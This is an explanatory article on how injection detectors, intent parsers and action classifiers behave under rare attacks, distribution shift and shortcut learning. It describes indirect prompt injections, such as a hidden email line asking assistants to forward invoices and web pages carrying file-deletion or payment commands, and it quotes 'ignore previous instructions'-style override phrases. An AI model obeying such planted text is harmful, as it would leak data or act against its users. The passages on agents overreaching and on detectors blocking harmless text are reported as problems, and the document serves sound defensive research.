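# Robustness of learned classifiers that parse untrusted instructions in AI systems

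## What these classifiers read and what they decide

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from labelled examples, whereas older filters follow rules written by a programmer. AI systems that act on people's behalf, such as email assistants, customer-service agents and coding tools, use learned classifiers to work out what a user wants, spot passages that try to take control of the system, and stop actions that nobody asked for. They need these classifiers because the large language model (LLM) at the centre of such a system produces its output from whatever text it receives, and the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach it in one sequence of words. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that these applications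 cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

Suppose a user gives an AI assistant access to her inbox and calendar and asks it to read her caterer's email and book the tasting it proposes. The email contains a date, a price list and, in white text on a white background, a sentence asking AI assistants to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The user cannot see that sentence, but the assistant's model receives it with the rest of the email. If the model treats it as a request to carry out, the assistant forwards the invoices.

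### Untrusted text and prompt injection

The whole email is untrusted text, meaning text from a source whose instructions the AI system has no reason to obey. The term does not imply bad intent. The assistant needs the date and should use it, but neither the caterer nor anyone who managed to add a line to her message has authority over the assistant. The sentence about the invoices is a prompt injection, which is text meant to make an AI system follow instructions that neither its operator (the business or developer that runs it) nor its user gave.

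In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, which is the output of an action such as a search, file read or database query. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, treats the two as different threat models because the adversary is the user in a direct injection, but in an indirect one is a third party who plants text where an honest user's assistant will find it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an indirect injection may work without any input from the user.

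In April 2026 Google published a scan for indirect injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge whether each match fit the surrounding document, and then reviewed the results by hand. The phrase search mostly returned harmless text, such as research papers and security articles that quote injections to explain them. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, a small number of attempts at data theft, and several pages with commands to delete the files on the reader's machine. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could be from a handful of detections or from thousands.

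Khodayari and his co-authors searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 27,860 matches. After a partly manual check, they confirmed 12,075 of these on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. Site operators had put most of them there themselves. The count is a minimum, since a phrase search misses injections in unusual words, and it covers public web pages rather than inboxes, where an attacker can write to a chosen victim. The injections were also weak. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

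The harm from a successful injection depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found a page with a fully specified PayPal transaction for agents that can make payments. An assistant that can only summarise pages could do little with it.

### Three jobs

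The caterer example has room for three classifiers, each with its own input.

An **intent parser** turns the user's request into a named intent and the values that the intent needs, called slots. Here the intent is "create calendar event" and the slots are the date, the time and the guest. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how people write to chatbots, frames the task as choosing from a predefined list of intents based on the user's first message. A company can then use the intent to route the conversation. Researchers score intents and slots separately because either can be wrong without the other. *SCOPE* (2026) applies intent parsing to air traffic control, where the intent is an instruction such as climb or descend and the slots are values such as altitude, speed and callsign. Its system identified 95.2% of intents correctly and scored 91.4% on F1, a measure defined below, for the slots.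 A wrong intent can make the assistant cancel a tasting that it should have booked. A wrong slot may be harder to notice, because the assistant does the right kind of thing on the wrong day. Both errors can happen without an attacker, but users also paste and forward text that other people wrote, so the parser sometimes reads untrusted text too.

A **detector** reads text and labels it as an injection or as benign. In the simplest arrangement, which Shire and Kim (2026) describe in *PIDS-Bench*, the detector receives one string, keeps no memory of earlier ones, and either blocks the string or forwards it to the LLM. In an agent, which is an LLM system that calls tools to finish a task, the detector screens every tool result before it reaches the model. In the example, it would read the caterer's entire email. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that tests should also use whole documents, because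 a detector's verdict on a bare malicious sentence does not measure its ability to find that sentence inside a document.

If the detector misses the sentence, the model receives it and may comply. If the detector flags a harmless email, the user loses the email and probably the task. An agent calls several tools per task, and each result is another chance for a false alarm that can end the work. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran detectors on 339 harmless tool results from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector, flagged 30.1% of the results, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

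An **action classifier** reads the action that an agent proposes, usually together with the user's request, and returns "allow" or "block". If the user asked to book a tasting and the agent proposed sending ten invoices to a stranger, the classifier could block the invoices without having seen the email. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier of this type for a coding agent, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Wrongly allowing an action can be irreversible, since nobody can recall the invoices, while wrongly blocking one causes a retry or an interruption, provided the system lets the agent try another way. An action classifier is also useful when there is no attacker, because agents misread requests and overreach on their own.

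### Four kinds of model

Developers build these classifiers from four common kinds of model.

The oldest is a word count with logistic regression. The program counts the words and short word sequences in a text, gives more weight to terms that few documents contain (the scheme has the name TF-IDF), and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

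Here each x is the weighted count of one term, each w is the weight that training sets for that term, and b is a constant. A term with a positive weight moves the score towards "injection". The model is fast, and anyone can list its weights to see which words drive its score. It captures almost no word order. Shire and Kim's version uses single words and word pairs, so a sentence that forbids an action can look nearly the same to it as one that commands the action.

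A fine-tuned encoder is a neural network that represents each word of a text as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. To fine-tune it, a developer takes an encoder already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and continues the training on labelled examples of the task. DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder, is the usual base for injection detectors. The versions in Liu's comparison have about 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than the LLMs they protect, so a system can run one on every tool result. An encoder accepts only a limited length of text, 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Shire and Kim's set-up, so a long email has to be split into segments.

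A linear probe is a logistic regression that takes an LLM's activations as input instead of word counts. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the LLM produces for every token as it processes a text. Training changes the probe's weights but not the LLM's. Since the LLM computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent an LLM through an interface do not get, and a probe fitted to one model does not work on another.

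The remaining option is to give a language model the text and a question written in ordinary language, then use its answer as the label. Liu gave two mid-sized open models the user's request and one tool result and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. Liu scored each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. A judge like this needs no training examples, and a developer can change its rule by editing a sentence. It needs more computation per input than an encoder, and it is not necessarily better. In Liu's main tests on two agent benchmarks, at a threshold that let 1% of harmless tool results raise an alarm, the two judges caught 54% to 78% of the injections, while the best dedicated detector caught 82% and 100%.

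According to *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), fine-tuned encoders are more accurate, faster and cheaper for intent parsing when labelled examples are plentiful and the list of intents stays fixed. An LLM is the better choice when intents keep changing or labelled examples are scarce.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of these models return a score that estimates the probability that the input is an attack. The surrounding system compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. A text that scores 0.7 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

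Once the threshold is set, every input falls into one of four groups: attacks caught (true positives, TP), attacks missed (false negatives, FN), benign items flagged (false positives, FP) and benign items passed (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that the classifier flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of attacks that it lets through. Recall is one minus this.
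- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also AUROC), measures a classifier's performance without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

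Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts and tested them on 3,918 others from the same mix of sources, about half of them attacks. Logistic regression on word counts reached an F1 of 0.966 and an AUC of 0.994, with a false positive rate of 5.1%. Fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.988 and an AUC of 0.998, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. Logistic regression takes less compute and comes close to DeBERTa on F1 and AUC, but it raises about four times as many false alarms.

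### When attacks are rare

False alarms matter so much because most inputs are harmless. If a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate reads 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, it will on average flag 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

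The detector raises 10,098 alarms and 99 of them are real, a precision of just under 1%. Anyone who had to review the alarms would read about a hundred harmless messages for each attack. Accuracy, the share of all inputs with the correct label, is 99%, and this is no comfort, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 benign items the same detector would catch 495, flag 5 by mistake, and have a precision of 99%. Only the mix of inputs has changed. With p for the share of attacks among all inputs, the base rate, the relation is:

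precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

For half of the alarms to be real at 100 attacks per million, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.01%.

When Shire and Kim recomputed the precision of their fine-tuned DeBERTa for rarer attacks, it fell from 0.893 with nine benign inputs per attack to 0.431 with 99 and 0.070 with 999. AUC does not reflect this drop because it does not depend on the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUC of 0.879 but produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one at a base rate of 2%. Because false alerts can outnumber true ones when attacks are rare, *PromptShield* (2025) puts a low false positive rate ahead of recall for injection detectors.

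The rate of 100 in a million is an assumption, and the true rate for any given assistant is usually unknown. At the 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for 8 attacks. In an inbox that an attacker has targeted, the ratio of false alarms to attacks would be far lower. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report precision over a plausible range of base rates, and suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of what the classifier reads. The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on the decision. A phone call to confirm a large bank transfer is a small nuisance compared with the loss it may prevent, and users will tolerate many more unnecessary calls than missing emails.

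## Why good test scores fail under distribution shift

Shire and Kim tested their detectors on prompts from the same mix of sources as the training prompts. This is the usual practice, and it measures how well a classifier handles new examples of the kinds of text it was trained on. In use, a detector processes inboxes, web pages and tool results that nobody sampled for its training set.

To state the problem exactly, let x be a text and y its correct label. Let P be the probability distribution that produced the training pairs (x, y), and Q the distribution that the classifier meets in use. The expected error of a classifier f on P is the probability that it mislabels a random pair from P:

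R_P(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P

R_Q(f) is the same quantity for Q. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ, and its cost to a given classifier is the gap

R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

A random test split of the training collection estimates R_P(f), but a developer who wants to deploy the classifier needs to know R_Q(f). A larger split only makes the estimate of R_P(f) more precise.

### How the data can change

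The joint probability of an input x and its label y factors as P(x) × P(y | x) or as P(y) × P(x | y). How a classifier fails under distribution shift depends on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes, for example because the topics or formats change, but the right label for any given text does not. A detector trained on chat messages might be run on spreadsheets and search results, or an LLM might have to call a tool after the developer has changed the tool's interface but not what it does. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies the second case, and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) simulates it by renaming tools, for example from "search_map_coordinates" to "lookup_location_latlong".

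Label shift occurs when the mix of attacks and harmless texts, P(y), changes but each kind of text looks the same as before. The expected error can then be a poor guide, because a detector that misses attacks more often than it flags harmless texts makes fewer errors as attacks become rarer, even while its precision falls sharply. Test sets can also consist mostly of attacks. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make an LLM break its own safety rules, on five sources excluded from the training data. Attacks make up 97% of that test set, so a program that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.985.

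Concept shift occurs when the meaning of "attack" changes, so that P(y | x) changes and the same text needs a different label. "Forward the last ten invoices to this address" is an ordinary request when the user types it and an injection when it arrives in a caterer's email. A detector that learned its labels from users' messages has learned the wrong label for that sentence in a tool result. Products also define attacks differently, with some counting any request for dangerous information as malicious and others counting only attempts to take over the system.

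The three kinds of shift often occur together. When a company moves its detector from a chatbot to an email assistant, the input format, the share of attacks and the rule for what counts as an attack all change.

### Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much detectors' test scores depend on the training and test texts coming from the same sources. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts are requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, direct and indirect injections, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include emails from the Enron archive and everyday questions to chatbots. The main classifier is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations at the final token of the user's message.

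The standard procedure is five-fold cross-validation. A program shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. A test text then nearly always has relatives from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes the relatives:

1. Set one dataset aside, say the Enron emails.
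2. Train the classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Score every text in the dataset set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set another aside and train a new classifier, until each dataset has had its turn.
5. Compute the accuracy on each dataset, and the AUC over all the scores together.

Researchers who study transfer between domains had already used this kind of test. Fomin applied it to 18 datasets of malicious prompts in 17 rounds, after merging two that share a password game.

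The probe had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits that came with six of the datasets. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, its AUC was 0.912. Out of 1,000 random pairs of an attack and a harmless text, the probe ranks about 4 wrongly under cross-validation and 88 under LODO. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more models, from Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen).

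| Model under the probe | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The cross-validation scores don't predict which probe will transfer. For the three added models, Fomin also picked the layer with the best LODO accuracy, which if anything inflates their LODO results.

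Each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and the probes may not use the same scale, so pooling their scores can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the AUC within single datasets ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655. The lowest was on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables.

Accuracy on the six datasets with official test splits shows how uneven the loss is.

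| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | mixed, half attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | harmless emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

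The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test split has only 116 texts, too few to distinguish a 2.5-point gap from no gap. The Enron row matters most for an email assistant. Every Enron text is harmless, so accuracy on that row is one minus the false positive rate, which rises from 0.8% to 17.4%. A developer who relied on the ordinary test would expect 8 false alarms per 1,000 business emails but might get 174.

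Results also depended on which model's activations the probe used. On InjecAgent, a set of injections inside tool results, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of attacks using Llama-3.1-8B's activations and none using Qwen-3.5-2B's.

### Learning the source instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. In these datasets, any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label. Every Mosscap text, for example, opens with the same instructions telling the model to guard a secret password. A classifier can label all 10,114 texts correctly by recognising those instructions, without learning what an extraction attempt looks like. This also works under cross-validation, because the instructions appear in both the training and test parts.

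LODO removes this shortcut and can even reverse it. When Enron is in the training data, the look of a business email is associated with the label "harmless". When Enron is held out, many of the remaining emails come from BIPIA and from LLMail, a collection of email injections, so the look of an email is associated with "attack" instead. This probably explains some of the false alarms on Enron, though Fomin did not test the explanation directly.

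Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap between cross-validation and LODO accuracy. The gap still averaged 12.5 points on five mixed datasets, which exclude BIPIA because 95% of it is malicious. A mixed dataset can also contain cues to the label, for instance if its compiler took the attacks from one source and the harmless texts from another.

Fomin tested how easily a model can recognise a text's source by training a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets the text came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an LLM's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in which each number ideally represents one recognisable concept. Using the raw activations, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time. A detector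 could therefore use information about the source, but this test cannot show that it does.

For that question Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder features and watched what happened to its weights as datasets left the training data. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The retention of the feature is the worst ratio over all the datasets:

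r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is the smallest ratio to the full weight, 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, so it remains associated with attacks whichever dataset is left out. Another feature also starts at 2.0 but has weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3. Its retention is 0.15, because most of its weight depended on the third dataset. A weight that changes sign gives a negative ratio, which is worse still.

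Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Some of these features look like real signs of an attack. Of the 14 Llama shortcuts, six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts as on harmless ones, so a developer who compared only those frequencies would have kept them. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was removed from the training data. If the required ratio were 2, only one of the 14 would pass as a sign of attack, so the split between obvious and disguised shortcuts depends on the ratio chosen.

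### Repairs that did not work

If shortcut features caused the gap, removing them should close it. Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, and its average AUC on the mixed datasets under LODO went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that the probe then uses other features that carry the same information.

Seven standard techniques for making a classifier transfer between sources did little better. The figures below are changes in overall LODO accuracy.

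- Domain-adversarial training penalises the classifier for using anything that lets a second network guess the dataset. It gained 0.4 points overall, but it gained 13 on BIPIA and lost 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no settings that were both better and stable.
- Two schemes that give texts from large datasets less weight lost 1.0 and 0.5 points.
- Giving each category of attack equal weight lost 0.8 points.
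- Balancing attacks against harmless texts changed accuracy by 0.1 points at most.
- Setting Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero gained 0.7 points.
- Deleting the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predict the dataset lost 1.75 points.

Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the 16 directions that identify the source must also carry information about attacks. Deleting those source directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the two kinds of information partly overlap and that a repair would have to separate them. Nobody tuned these techniques exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

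Lack of coverage may also explain part of the gap. When LODO removes a dataset, it removes superficial cues, but it may also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, which the classifier then can't be expected to recognise. Fomin's comparison with a harsher test suggests that coverage matters. When training excluded a whole category of text instead of one dataset, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while accuracy on indirect injections barely moved, from 62.3% to 61.6%. Fomin does not say how much of the gap comes from each cause.

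### Released detectors on the same texts

Fomin also tested three detectors that developers can download. PromptGuard 2 is a small encoder from Meta for detecting injections and jailbreaks, LlamaGuard is Meta's LLM for classifying unsafe conversations, and the third is Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge whether the text is safe. Comparing recall is only fair at equal false positive rates, so the last column gives the LODO probe's recall at the threshold where its false positive rate matches that of the detector beside it.

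| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Indirect injections caught | Caught by the probe at the same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

The probe beats only two of the three on indirect attacks at equal false positive rates, although Fomin writes in the paper's introduction that it beats all three. At PromptGuard 2's very low false positive rate, the probe catches fewer of these attacks than PromptGuard 2 does, and such low rates are the ones that matter when attacks are rare. The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because Fomin set its thresholds on the same harmless datasets used to measure the false positive rates. A developer cannot do this for text that has yet to arrive.

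The judge's results depended heavily on how Fomin worded its question. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The wording that caught 93% also led it to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

Two DeBERTa-based injection detectors made opposite errors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of Fomin's harmless texts but caught only 8% of the indirect injections, while Deepset v2 caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of the same harmless texts. Shire and Kim likewise found that a shift can lower recall in one detector and raise false alarms in another. ProtectAI v2 also missed every plain harmful request, but this may be a difference of definition, since a blunt request for dangerous information is not an attempt to take over the system. ProtectAI v2's false alarm rate also varied with the data, rising to 30.1% on Liu's harmless tool results.

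LODO only approximates real use, because it treats each dataset as a stand-in for a new environment. It understates the gap if the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic, and it can err either way if they are unrepresentative. It also doesn't test against an attacker who rewords an injection until it passes. Fomin recommends that developers choose datasets with different formats and kinds of attack, and use the dataset classifier to check how distinguishable they are. LODO requires one training run per dataset, which takes minutes for logistic regression but much longer for a fine-tuned encoder. According to *Confidently Wrong*, another evaluation, Gate AI, already combines leave-one-dataset-out testing with a single threshold fixed at a low false positive rate, to test whether a threshold chosen on some datasets still works on the next.

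### Reworded requests and extra tools

Intent parsers face distribution shift even when every user is honest, because people phrase the same request in many ways. In many AI systems, an LLM now does the parser's job through tool calling, also known as function calling. It receives descriptions of the available tools, picks one and fills in its arguments. The tool corresponds to the intent and the arguments to the slots.

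Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested nine LLMs on 200 requests from the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They had another LLM reword each request without changing its meaning, and a manual check of 50 rewordings found no errors. Every model was less accurate on the reworded requests, with relative drops of 8% to 19%. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.5%.

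Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of that drop to exact-match scoring rather than to models misunderstanding the requests. For example, one request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reworded version said "Miami,FL". The models put "Miami, FL" in the location slot, and the scoring program marked it wrong because it accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched slot values like this one. Such errors could still matter in practice, because a real weather service with an equally strict list would also reject "Miami, FL".

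*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) largely removed this complication by telling the rewording model to leave names, places, numbers and dates unchanged. Across 21 models and 199 requests, rewording lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, and by 8.5 points for the worst-affected model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Each model's change is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so no single drop is clearly different from zero, although accuracy fell for 18 of the 21 models. Together, the two studies suggest that current models cope well with new sentence structures but have trouble with slot values that can take several forms.

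Two to four typos in a request lowered the 21 models' scores by 3 to 13 points, about 8 on average. *AgentRobustBench* gives a headline loss of under 5% for noisy text because it averages typos with reworded requests and reworded tool descriptions, and the rewording had almost no effect. Even on clean requests, the models got only 52% to 78% right.

The list of tools can also shift. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to each request's list, which had averaged 2.7 tools, and accuracy fell by 1% to 8%, or 2 to 15 more wrong answers out of 200. For example, when asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of one that looks up a team. Zhou and colleagues found larger losses, mostly 10 to 20 points, in a harder test where most of the added tools had the same name as the right one. Such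 duplicates occur in practice when two tool servers register the same name.

Misleading names were even worse. When a request asked for the cheapest or fastest option and the list contained a rival to the correct tool, accuracy fell by about 40 points on average. The models most often erred by picking a tool whose name suggested efficiency but whose description gave a higher cost. They were relying on names as a shortcut, like a detector that recognises a dataset instead of an attack. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often LLMs choose it over its competitors (*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*).

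Larger models were more accurate overall but did not reliably lose less accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter version of one model, LoopTool, lost 50.9 points to misleading tool information, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 42.9.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model on altered requests and tool lists instead of clean ones. Its accuracy on clean requests stayed the same, and misleading tool information lowered its accuracy by 33.1 points instead of 45.0. To test whether this training helps with changes it doesn't include, they left misleading tool information out of the training data. Accuracy on cases with misleading tool information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when the training data included such cases. So some of the benefit transfers, but most of it depends on the developer foreseeing the change.

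### Requests that fit no known intent

An intent parser with a fixed list of intents can also fail when a user asks for something that is not on the list. Suppose the list contains "create event", "cancel event" and "forward email", and the user asks whether the caterer can handle a nut allergy. A parser that must choose from the list will return one of the three, and the assistant may forward an email that nobody meant to send. Here Q contains a label that has zero probability under P, so no score on P can reveal the failure.

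Researchers call such requests out-of-scope and usually add a label for them. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) compares LLMs with BERT, an older and much smaller encoder, and with combinations of the two. The BERT models were best overall at detecting out-of-scope requests but worst at telling the known intents apart. Every LLM detected out-of-scope requests better when it had fewer known intents to choose from, and the paper argues that a long list hurts LLMs more than smaller models. The tests used conversations among several people, so the size of the effect may differ for an assistant with one user. A developer can shorten the list by having a small model pick the most likely intents first, but if that model drops the right intent, the LLM will label a legitimate request as out of scope.

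## Spurious correlation and the blocking of harmless text

The probes in Fomin's tests could exploit clues about which dataset a text came from. A detector can also rely on a single word. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions is the best-known form of prompt injection, and collections of attacks contain many variations on it, so "ignore" is correlated with the label "attack" in the training data. In office email, the word mostly appears in harmless requests like "please ignore my last email".

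The invented counts below show the effect.

| | Contains "ignore" | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Training, harmless texts | 3 | 997 | 1,000 |
| In use, attacks | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| In use, harmless texts | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

In training, 300 of the 303 texts that contain the word are attacks, or 99%. In use, 2 of 2,000 are, or 0.1%, which is also the share of attacks among all 100,000 texts. The word therefore carries no information in use, because attackers now mostly avoid it and ordinary people write it all the time. A logistic regression with this word as its only feature would learn the weight

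w = ln[ (300/700) / (3/997) ] ≈ 4.96

The correct weight for the word in deployment is ln[ (2/98) / (1,998/97,902) ] = 0. The trained model gives every text with the word a score of 0.99, so at any ordinary threshold it flags 1,998 harmless messages to catch two attacks. More training data from the same collections would not change the learned weight.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe when such a shortcut forms in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

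I(surface feature; label) ≫ I(intent; label)

In a correctly labelled dataset, no surface feature can be more informative about the label than the intent, because the intent determines the label. But training will still favour a surface feature that is nearly as informative and much easier to compute, unless the data also contain harmless texts that look like attacks. Li et al. note that datasets for training defences lack such texts.

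Real detectors have weights like those of the invented detector. In the word-count model that Shire and Kim trained, "tool" has a weight of 5.88, "internal" 5.83, "disregard" 5.18 and "system" 5.11. Of 872 harmless prompts they checked from public collections, 22.7% contained terms for overriding instructions and 39.2% referred to systems, tools or context. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that would resist hijacking. The largest weights belong to common words such as "and" and "the", which cannot indicate an attack and probably reflect differences in how the two halves of the training data were written.

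Over-defence is blocking harmless text because it superficially resembles an attack. It can happen without machine learning. Shire and Kim wrote a short list of keyword rules, which flagged none of the harmless texts in their ordinary test and caught only 3.5% of the attacks. The same rules flagged 22.9% of harmless texts about security and prompts.

### NotInject and retraining on biased words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure over-defence.

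1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed words that are not typical of attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the rest from 1 to 5, and 113 words remained.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three of these trigger words, 113 sentences for each number.
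4. The model checked the sentences for accidental injections, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

Li and Liu measured how often each detector flagged these 339 sentences, how often it flagged ordinary harmless texts, and how many attacks it caught, averaged over two attack collections.

| Detector | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
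| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that seldom flags anything, such as LlamaGuard 3, scores nearly 100% on it. Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's accuracy of 56.6% as close to random guessing, but a comparison with 50% means little on such a test set. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flag about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words explain only part of their false positives. ProtectAI v2 is the clearest case of over-defence, since its false positive rate is three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary text. It flags 23.9% of the NotInject sentences with one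 trigger word, 52.2% with two and 54.0% with three.

Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, with a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free. The method is "free" because it needs no special dataset of harmless text that resembles attacks.

1. Fine-tune DeBERTa on 20 public datasets, plus 435 injections that GPT-4o-mini wrote in 17 formats such as emails, spreadsheets and log files. The full training set has about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections.
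2. Feed the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so each token that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around random combinations of one to three flagged tokens, and screen them for anything harmful.
4. Add these sentences to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

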